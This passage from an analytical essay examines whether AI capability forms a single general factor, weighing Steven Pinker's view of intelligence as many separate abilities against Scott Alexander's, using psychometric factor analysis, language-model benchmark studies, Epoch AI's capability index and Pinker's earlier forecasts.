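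Pinker took the same view in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that in AI "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question, all of which a four-year-old can do. He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts long before those of gardeners.

Machines now do some things on his list better than others. Phones recognise faces, and language models answer questions better than any four-year-old. Robots can walk across a room and pick up a pencil, but nobody would yet trust one to do these things as well as a child in an unfamiliar, untidy house. BabyVision also supports Moravec, since small children beat most of the models at tasks that adults do almost without noticing.

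How long ago an ability evolved doesn't predict very well how hard it is for machines. Recognising faces is older than our species, and computers learned to do it once engineers had millions of labelled photographs. Children understand speech long before they can do algebra, yet GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech. The supply of training examples seems to be a better predictor. If so, Moravec's paradox reflects which data people happened to have, and robots should improve as companies collect more recordings of physical work.

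The other half of the paradox, that problems that are hard for people are easy for machines, was never true in general. For example, most of the 68 Erdős problems were still unsolved at the end of October 2026.

### Does unevenness show a lack of understanding?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the unevenness reflects more than a lack of practice. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she points out that we can usually predict that a person who is good at one thing will be good at similar things, but we often can't predict this for AI systems.

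Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the small kiwis still count. A model that only recognises the usual form of such problems might subtract the five. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse with such details than without them.

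Mitchell argues that a system that understood the problem wouldn't fail so easily. She concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have, "those internal models are not like ours". She attributes the difference to how people and these systems learn. People explore the world with their bodies because they are curious and care about what happens to them, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word in text that others wrote.

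She also distrusts the high scores. The test questions may have been in a model's training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Or a model may be right for the wrong reason. A network described in 2018 was good at spotting cancerous moles, partly because doctors had often photographed the cancerous ones next to a ruler.

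These are good reasons to doubt many benchmark scores, but they don't apply equally to every facet. Astra couldn't have memorised solutions to the Erdős problems, because nobody had found any, and the Lean checker rejects a proof with a faulty step even if its conclusion is right. The kiwi experiment and the GPT-4 result also involved much older models, so we can't infer from them whether the small kiwis would mislead Astra.

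Some of the weak facets are improving too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, and the score for vision from 0 to 4. BabyVision scores rose again during 2026. We might expect the failures to persist while everything else improved if they came from an unbridgeable difference between predicting text and living in the world. Three of the ten abilities do fit that pattern, since GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly.

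Mitchell could reply that scores would also rise if companies trained their models on the tests. The BabyVision questions have been public since January, and Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 examples for training. Such training may well explain some of the improvement between January and November, but it can't explain why the same four models did better when they could enlarge the picture, because their training hadn't changed. At least some of what looks like missing understanding in these models is therefore difficulty seeing detail in the picture.

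## The evidence for a general factor

GPT-5's uneven scores show differences among the abilities of a single system. Psychologists more often give the same tests to many people and ask whether those who do well on one also do well on the rest. People who do well on one test generally do well on the others, and Alexander argues that the same is true of rats, primates and successive language models. He says the models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without having been trained specifically for those skills.

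This is awkward for Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of separate gadgets, because there is no obvious reason why separate gadgets should all improve together. Alexander adds that Pinker has written ably about the same pattern in people.

### How to compute it

A general factor, or g, gives each test-taker a single score that captures what their results on many different tests have in common. Suppose a few hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and memory, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6. (A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all.) The calculation goes like this:

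1. Subtract each test's average from its scores and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Every test now has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Write the correlations in a four-by-four grid, the correlation matrix. It has 1 in the four diagonal cells, because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and 0.6 in the other twelve.
3. Find the weighted total of the four scores that varies most from person to person, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of this total is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.
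4. Divide it by the number of tests, which equals the total variance.

The four tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the weighted total is a quarter of the sum of all sixteen cells in the correlation matrix, or (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) / 4 = 2.8. One component therefore accounts for 2.8 / 4, or 70%, of the variance, and the other three for 10% each.

For k tests that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The formula gives 25% even for four uncorrelated tests, so percentages from a handful of tests look more impressive than they are. The share also depends on the method. The steps above describe principal component analysis. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance that the tests share, and would give 60% for the four correlated tests above.

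The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a figure like 70% doesn't require a single underlying ability. Suppose a mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. Four such tests would produce roughly the same matrix as before and the same 70%, although this mind has no general ability.

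### People and other animals

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures. The average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance in scores, according to studies cited in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). The general factor also predicts job performance, education and health, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

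Psychologists disagree about what causes the general factor, g. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or a particular network in the brain. The statistical pattern could also come from Thomson's overlapping processes, or from abilities that help one another grow, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history and mathematics. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the pattern itself, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. The evidence for the pattern is excellent, but it doesn't establish that the capacity exists.

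Researchers have also reported general factors among mice, dogs, orangutans and deer, but each of those studies compares animals of a single species. To say that chimpanzees are smarter than mice, as Alexander does, we need a factor that runs across species. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland looked for one in *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011). They searched the scientific literature for reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another, and corrected for how much scientists had studied each species.

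Species that scored high on one of the five measures tended to score high on the others. Species with higher overall scores also tended to have larger brains and to learn better in laboratory tests. Reader and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support a primate mind made of independently evolving modules. But the data depend on what researchers choose to report. Someone who already thinks capuchins are clever may be quicker to write up a capuchin doing something clever, and correcting for the number of papers doesn't remove that bias.

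Alexander says that Evan MacLean and colleagues extended something similar to birds. Their 2014 paper is called *The Evolution of Self-Control*, and it is narrower than he implies. They gave 36 species, birds and mammals, two tasks. In one, an animal had found food several times under the same cup, then watched the experimenter move it to another, and had to avoid looking under the old one. In the other, it had learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and it had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. (An animal that keeps bumping into the plastic is behaving like James's iron filings.)

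Species with larger brains did better, which fits Alexander's picture. But both tasks measure whether an animal can hold back an obvious response. Two tasks also can't show much about a general factor, because by the formula above, the larger component of any two positively correlated tests accounts for more than half the variance.

### What the studies of language models found

Factor analysis needs many test-takers, and until about 2023 there were too few capable language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was an early attempt, with 29 models and 27 tasks. It found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The three were still related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language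 modelling.

Studies with more models have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. All 66 pairs among their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. This is partly because models don't get tired or nervous and can answer thousands of questions, so random noise lowers the correlations less. On the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63, still higher than in people.

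The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which used roughly a hundred public models. One component explained about 80% of the variance in standard benchmark scores, and three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

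Differences in when the models were released could partly explain all these figures. Among children aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years.

Krakauer tested for this. He had complete scores on five benchmarks for 19 models, and the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then estimated the score expected from each model's release date and analysed only how far the model was above or below it. The component still explained 77%. So a model that does better on science questions than its release date predicts tends to do better in programming too. Nineteen models is a small sample, but this is the most persuasive result because it removes the most obvious alternative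 explanation.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance carried by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variance the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 | 8 | About 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

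The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is much weaker. When he split the models by period, using four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% in the year to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% from September 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. He suggests that models are starting to specialise. But the three figures are based on eight, seven and four models respectively, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. The later models also had similar scores near the top of the older tests, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

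After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities underneath. The average is not good evidence of that, because all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component he removed. The remainders for each model therefore had to add up to about zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero correlate at −0.25 on average whatever they measure. The pairs that still correlated positively are more interesting. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

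### One number from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method, which addresses the lack of any single test that covers the whole history of models. Easy benchmarks can't separate good models from very good ones, and every early model scored zero on the hard ones.

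Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They then assume that:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% when the capability equals the difficulty. The slope controls how sharply scores rise around that point. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

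The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The formula can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

Epoch AI's published index uses the same approach on a scale that is easier to read. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch AI gave Astra 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so Astra's score being a third higher than GPT-4's doesn't mean it is a third more capable. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, and Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5, or about 70% of that gap.

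The evidence for a general factor is how well a single capability number per model accounts for benchmark scores and predicts other results. A rising index isn't evidence in itself, because the method assumes that one number is enough. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The capability numbers also predicted METR's measure of how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete, which wasn't among the benchmarks used to produce them. They accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that measure, against 62% for a typical single benchmark.

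The formula's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one for identifying where a photograph was taken, while several of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component in much the same data, which he named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it tend to be strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model.

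The index also depends on how the benchmarks are divided, since splitting one into two similar halves would almost double its weight without any change in the models. Dividing mathematics into arithmetic, algebra and geometry raises a similar problem.

### The horsepower comparison

Pinker compared g to horsepower in 2022, four years before Alexander's letter. He described g as a variable that adds together many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals, but denied that it is a mechanism.

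A petrol car and an electric car can both have 300 horsepower and share almost no working parts. The number helps to predict how quickly each will climb a hill, but a mechanic couldn't repair either car from that number alone. Thomson's example of a mind with 100 unrelated processes shows that g could also be a summary that helps to predict performance without identifying the processes behind it.

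Alexander, however, doesn't need a mechanism, because a summary is enough to rank later models above earlier ones. We can say that one car is more powerful than another even though horsepower doesn't explain how engines work. Pinker's comparison to horsepower also partly supports Alexander's view, since horsepower is a single scale with no fixed upper end.

Pinker's case is stronger when the question is what will improve next. Across cars, horsepower probably correlates with good brakes and comfortable seats, because expensive cars tend to have better versions of everything. But if you fit a bigger engine to a cheap car, the brakes stay as they were. Likewise, a correlation across existing AI models doesn't show what would happen if engineers improved one part of a model and left the rest alone. So far they have mostly improved everything at once, and as long as they keep doing that, Alexander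 can reasonably expect most abilities to keep rising together.

### Rising together while staying uneven

A strong general factor sounds incompatible with a profile in which a model is brilliant at mathematics and poor at vision. In fact they are perfectly compatible, because of the step in which researchers subtract each test's average. After that, a test on which models average 15% looks the same as one on which they average 70%. Here are some invented scores:

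| | Mathematics | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Middle model | 60 | 70 | 15 |
| New model | 90 | 90 | 25 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 75 | 95 |

Among the three models, every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1, and one component accounts for all of the variance. Yet the newest model still sees far worse than the adult. Similarly, in Ilić and Gignac's real data, the models averaged 74% on a reading comprehension test and 18% on school arithmetic problems, but the two tests correlated at 0.69.

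Adding the adult to the sample lowers the correlation between mathematics and vision from 1 to 0. So even if there is a general factor among people and another among language models, a single factor may not cover both. We would need one that does to put people and machines on the same scale.

The three models also keep the same order whatever weights we choose. This limits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, because an arbitrary choice of weights matters little when abilities rise and fall together. But the order of the adult and the new model still depends on the weights, so Alexander has good reason to rank GPT-6 above GPT-3 but less reason to place people on the same line.

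The same distinction explains Mitchell's complaint in The Yale Review that skills are harder to predict in AI than in people. A model that beats another at mathematics probably writes better programs too, but a model that does mathematics better than most people may not see better than most people.

### What the samples leave out

The tests in these studies are narrow. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one collection of exam questions, and two of those were history tests that correlated at 0.97. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac call their result artificial general *ability* rather than general intelligence. They also leave open whether the models have anything more than achievement, meaning what a student has learned for an exam. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all text. Ho and colleagues include a few visual benchmarks, and vision is one of the areas where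 Claudiness appears.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with scores on other tests. For example, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store new memories at all. A study of those two models and others like them would have to drop the memory test, and its general factor would look just as strong as if the weakness didn't exist. The same applies to motor skill, since most language models can't move anything.

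The models aren't independent, as people in a study are meant to be. Companies train them on much of the same text from the internet, and many of those on Hugging Face are modified copies of other models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and threw out most of them for this reason, though the results barely changed when they kept more. Companies also know which benchmarks journalists and customers look at. A company that works hard to raise its score on one well-known test will probably work on the others too, and the scores will correlate because of that effort.

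Money has a similar effect. Rich schools tend to have better orchestras, football teams and science results than poor ones, even though playing the violin and playing football are different skills. Likewise, a company that spends ten times as much on training a model can improve many separate abilities at once. In Ruan and colleagues' study, the main components rose steadily with the computing power used in training within each family of similar models. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its size, so size alone accounts for about 29% of the variation in general scores. But size is a poor measure of spending, because a small model trained for longer can outperform a larger one.

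The LessWrong post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* attributes the human general factor largely to the fact that nearly all people have brains built in much the same way. AI systems can differ much more, so we should expect their scores on different tests to correlate less strongly. The studies above seem to contradict this, since they found higher correlations than those in people. But nearly all the models they sampled are transformers trained first to predict text, so these models may resemble one another at least as closely as people do. A fairer test would include chess programs, self-driving cars, robots and weather-forecasting programs. Most of these would score zero on most of the tests, and any remaining general factor would be much weaker.

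## Whether many dimensions rule out machines that surpass people

Even if one factor runs through all language models, people may not belong on the same line as the models. Pinker goes much further than that. He calls it nonsensical to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", and in 2022 he forecast that there would be no omnipotent superintelligence and no AGI, "just better and better gadgets". His reasoning is roughly this:

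1. Intelligence is a collection of abilities, each suited to certain goals and environments.
2. No correct formula combines these abilities into one quantity.
3. "More intelligent than people" therefore has no clear meaning.
4. We therefore shouldn't expect a machine that is more intelligent than people.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. A machine that did better than people at every mental task people care about would surpass them overall however we weighted the tasks, just as an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon wins under any points table.

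Superintelligence is usually defined in this form already, as greatly exceeding people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. This definition also avoids the circularity Pinker complains about, because we can list the tasks (proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses, drafting contracts) without using the word "smarter".

His objection applies to some claims about AI. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams. "1,000 times smarter" means very little because there is no unit of smartness to multiply, though the claim that a machine is more capable than humans in every field makes sense without one.

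Pinker also has a point about the word "when", because no single date marks machines surpassing people. Machines passed the best chess players in 1997 and out-argued elite debaters in 2026, but they still can't tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as a person. The question still makes sense, though. People reach full height, earn wages and develop good judgement at different ages, so nobody can name the day a child became an adult, but we can easily tell that a forty-year-old is an adult and a five-year-old isn't.

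### A world of better gadgets

Pinker's forecast of better and better gadgets is compatible with machines surpassing people at everything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in a comment below *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the exchange he hosted on his blog. He supposed for the sake of argument that every AI would keep to a narrow goal, such as proving a particular theorem, writing a hit romantic comedy, or writing a popular book on cognitive science with plenty of jokes, and that each would beat the best people in the world at its goal.

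People could still paint and prove theorems, but only as a hobby, because a machine would have done it better. Aaronson compared this future to a giant preschool or retirement home run by AI. He preferred it to enslavement, but thought it was reason enough to start working on how to control such machines.

None of the gadgets in this story is generally intelligent, and the story doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Pinker asks who cares whether the best automatic driver would also be a good babysitter. It doesn't matter if a different machine is the best babysitter, because people have still fallen behind at both jobs.

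Other readers thought Pinker had dismissed general intelligence too quickly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed calling a system usefully general if it could do above-average work in 80% of professions, starting with those people can do remotely. Pinker had argued that a play can be smart under professional basketball rules and stupid under college rules. Another commenter, Andrew Gauthier, agreed, but wrote that the same player can think of good plays under both sets of rules, so one intelligence can come up with different strategies for different environments.

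### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, so he gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Its makers give it the physics Einstein knew in 1904. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and the program would take less than four days.

Aaronson then imagined adding fast versions of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, in thousands of copies that could talk to one another. He thought people would soon have little intellectual work left beyond understanding what these programs produced and putting it into practice.

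The program could in principle work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Pinker can't easily deny this, because it follows from the computational theory of mind, which he has defended for decades. Aaronson didn't expect engineers to build AI that way, but he wanted to show that at least one possible machine would plainly deserve the name. That leaves only the engineering question of whether anyone can build something like it.

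Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs to make it submit to a world government, and if he had thought faster, he would have made the same proposal sooner.

Pinker is right that speed doesn't turn bad judgement into good judgement. But his examples don't affect the physics, and a commenter, Mateus Araújo, wrote that getting special and general relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. Aaronson had also included a crowd of experts, who could make up for one another's weaknesses.

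Pinker also argued that speed helps very little with a search that grows exponentially. Suppose we write theories as strings of bits, so that each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A thousandfold speed-up covers about ten doublings, so a blind search that used to get through every theory up to 50 bits long would now get only as far as 60. To find a true theory, a scientist has to know where to look, which Pinker called the quality of intelligence, as opposed to its speed.

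Aaronson called this reply a "switcheroo", because he had first assumed a program with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and only then imagined speeding it up. He is right, since Einstein didn't try theories at random and a program with his talent wouldn't either.

Ernest Davis, who had worked with Marcus on finding GPT-3's mistakes, made a better objection. He argued that a scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution would, if sped up a thousandfold, produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity within a week, but he doubted that we could know how much more would follow. Einstein's career gives this doubt some support, since he spent decades on an alternative to quantum mechanics that led nowhere.

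Aaronson conceded that a thousand years of Einstein might yield little more than the historical Einstein did, though he considered that a radical starting assumption. But Davis's objection limits only how far ahead the machine would get, since even in his version it would take about a week to do a decade's worth of some of the best physics ever done.

### Where would progress stop?

Alexander makes the case with real models. In 2022 Marcus was asking GPT models questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put two there and then add another. GPT-3 couldn't answer them reliably, but GPT-4 could. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen at today's level or just below the human one.

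That is a good reply to Pinker, because his definition puts no ceiling on any ability. The limits he mentions, such as that no physical system can foresee everything, also apply to people, so they can't show that machines will fall short of human ability.

A few tasks do have a ceiling. The adults in the BabyVision study counted blocks in a pile without a mistake, so a machine could at best equal them. Defenders of the concept of superintelligence can accept this, since the usual definition only requires surpassing people in "virtually all" domains.

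In the September 2026 letter that Alexander was answering, Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others. He kept this view in his November essay, judging by *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in which the novelist Ayn Rand grades both men's work. Robbins has her give Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" and ask Alexander what the machine is supposed to be smarter at.

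Alexander can say that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at "nearly everything that researchers test", but to predict that a future model will surpass people, he has to argue separately that it will do so in mathematics, vision, memory and each of the other abilities on the list. These predictions don't need a single scale, but each needs its own evidence, and some have less than others. For example, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing new memories. Pinker's objection therefore divides Alexander's prediction into many separate ones without refuting it, and Alexander could be right about most of them and wrong about a few.

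### Thinking faster and finding out

Pinker also has an argument that doesn't depend on how many dimensions intelligence has. Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the state of every particle, could calculate the future without running experiments, but a real system has to test its explanations against reality. It can't speed up a clinical trial by thinking faster. Pinker concludes that understanding doesn't obey Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

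How much this matters depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a research project needs, and a machine thinks s times as fast as a person. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. For a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it gives:

| Share of the project spent thinking | How many times faster the project goes |
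|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Pinker is therefore right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. But the formula applies only if the machine needs the same experiments as a person, and a better thinker might need fewer. Sometimes the experiments have already been done. Araújo argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have had the theory 43 years before Einstein.

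Deutsch agrees with Pinker about experiments. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he called runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. He still said he was sure somebody would build an AGI one day, though he saw no sign of it yet. He also held that no machine could compute more than an AGI, because nothing can exceed a universal computer.

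These views are consistent because the argument from knowledge concerns how quickly a mind can learn about the world, not which minds can exist. It also applies to people, so it gives no reason to think they will stay ahead of machines. A machine that has to wait for the same clinical trials as everyone else could still be a better doctor than any person.

### Theorems and an enzyme

If Pinker's argument is right, fast thinking should help most in mathematics, because a mathematician can check a proof without doing an experiment. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #189* that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of about three hours of high-end computing per question.

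If even a modest share of these proofs hold up, Pinker overgeneralized when he wrote that knowledge doesn't come from "running an algorithm faster and faster". In the same 2019 essay, he counted patterns that correspond to mathematical and logical truths as knowledge, so in mathematics more computing can produce more knowledge without new data about the world.

How much it has produced is less clear, because nobody independent of OpenAI had verified the whole collection. Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, but a person still has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted proved. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. When finding a proof takes three hours, checking it can easily take longer. If one expert spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take nearly 14 years.

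The same delay affected a bigger claim in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams reported that the claim was still unverified.

Biology fits Pinker's argument better. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). By that account, Claude relied on observations that people had gathered at the pace of laboratory work, however quickly it reasoned.

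The disagreement about credit leaves it unclear how much Claude added. But even if the crucial idea was Claude's, it worked with data that other people had collected. Theoretical physicists do the same, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. A machine could become better than any biologist at interpreting data and still have to wait for new data.

### What Pinker forecast

Alexander presents Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 as a series of failed predictions. The record is a little more mixed than that.

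| Year | Pinker's claim | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI is restricted to problems where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary" | Overtaken: models write long proofs that a computer can check |
| 2019 | Each system has "little ability to leap to problems it was not set up to solve" | Largely overtaken: GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games without instructions |
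| 2022 | Will each larger GPT avoid the last one's blunders? "Perhaps, though I doubt it" | Overtaken for simple blunders like the trophy sum |
| 2022 | "No one is using GPT-3 to answer their email" or to write a legal brief | Overtaken by GPT-3's successors |
| 2022 | There will be "no omnipotent superintelligence" | Still true, but almost nothing could have refuted it |
| 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Depends on the unit |

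The two claims from 2019 were mostly fair descriptions of AI at the time. But Pinker used them as a reason to doubt that AI would suddenly take over. They could support that doubt only if the limits they described were going to last, and those limits lasted only a few years.

The 2023 remark comes from an interview with the Harvard Gazette in which, according to Alexander, Pinker noted that the AIs of the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Whether AIs have improved exponentially since then depends on what we measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates the length of task that each model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about six doublings in 29 months. METR later lowered its figures for recent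 models by up to 20%, which hardly changes the trend. On Epoch AI's index, however, the same two models are 24 points apart, and the leading score has been rising by a fairly steady number of points a year.

Both measures describe the same progress, so whether it is "exponential" depends on the unit. That is close to Pinker's own complaint about treating intelligence as a quantity. Still, Alexander has the stronger argument here, because a minute of work means something outside the benchmark, unlike a point on the index.

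Pinker has admitted to underestimating language models, as IT之家 reported, so readers have good reason to discount his next doubt about what the models will be able to do. But his mistaken forecast doesn't show that his definition of intelligence is wrong, because a definition doesn't predict how fast engineers will make progress. A definition is wrong if it puts things in the wrong category, as Pinker's 2018 wording may do by not counting an expert's quick recognition of the right method as intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in nearly the same words as Pinker, yet Legg went on to help found DeepMind to build a general AI.

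The forecasts failed because of Pinker's separate doubt that making neural networks bigger would be enough. In 2022 he contrasted this with adding different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a way of reasoning with explicit statements. He thought the networks were crippled by having no model of the world. Since then, networks of the same general kind have become good at arithmetic, programming and unfamiliar games. He could fairly answer that engineers have also trained the networks to reason at length before answering, and connected them to proof checkers and other programs.

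Pinker separated the engineering question from the scientific question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does, and his evidence on the scientific question has held up better. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, because they need people and situations to make sense of the words, while GPT-3 learned from text alone. Toddlers' speech is also very different from the output of a half-trained GPT. Larger models don't change either fact. But this evidence is no reason to think that machines will stay behind us. Pinker himself compared AI to airplanes and wrote that an artificial system can exceed a natural one while working differently.
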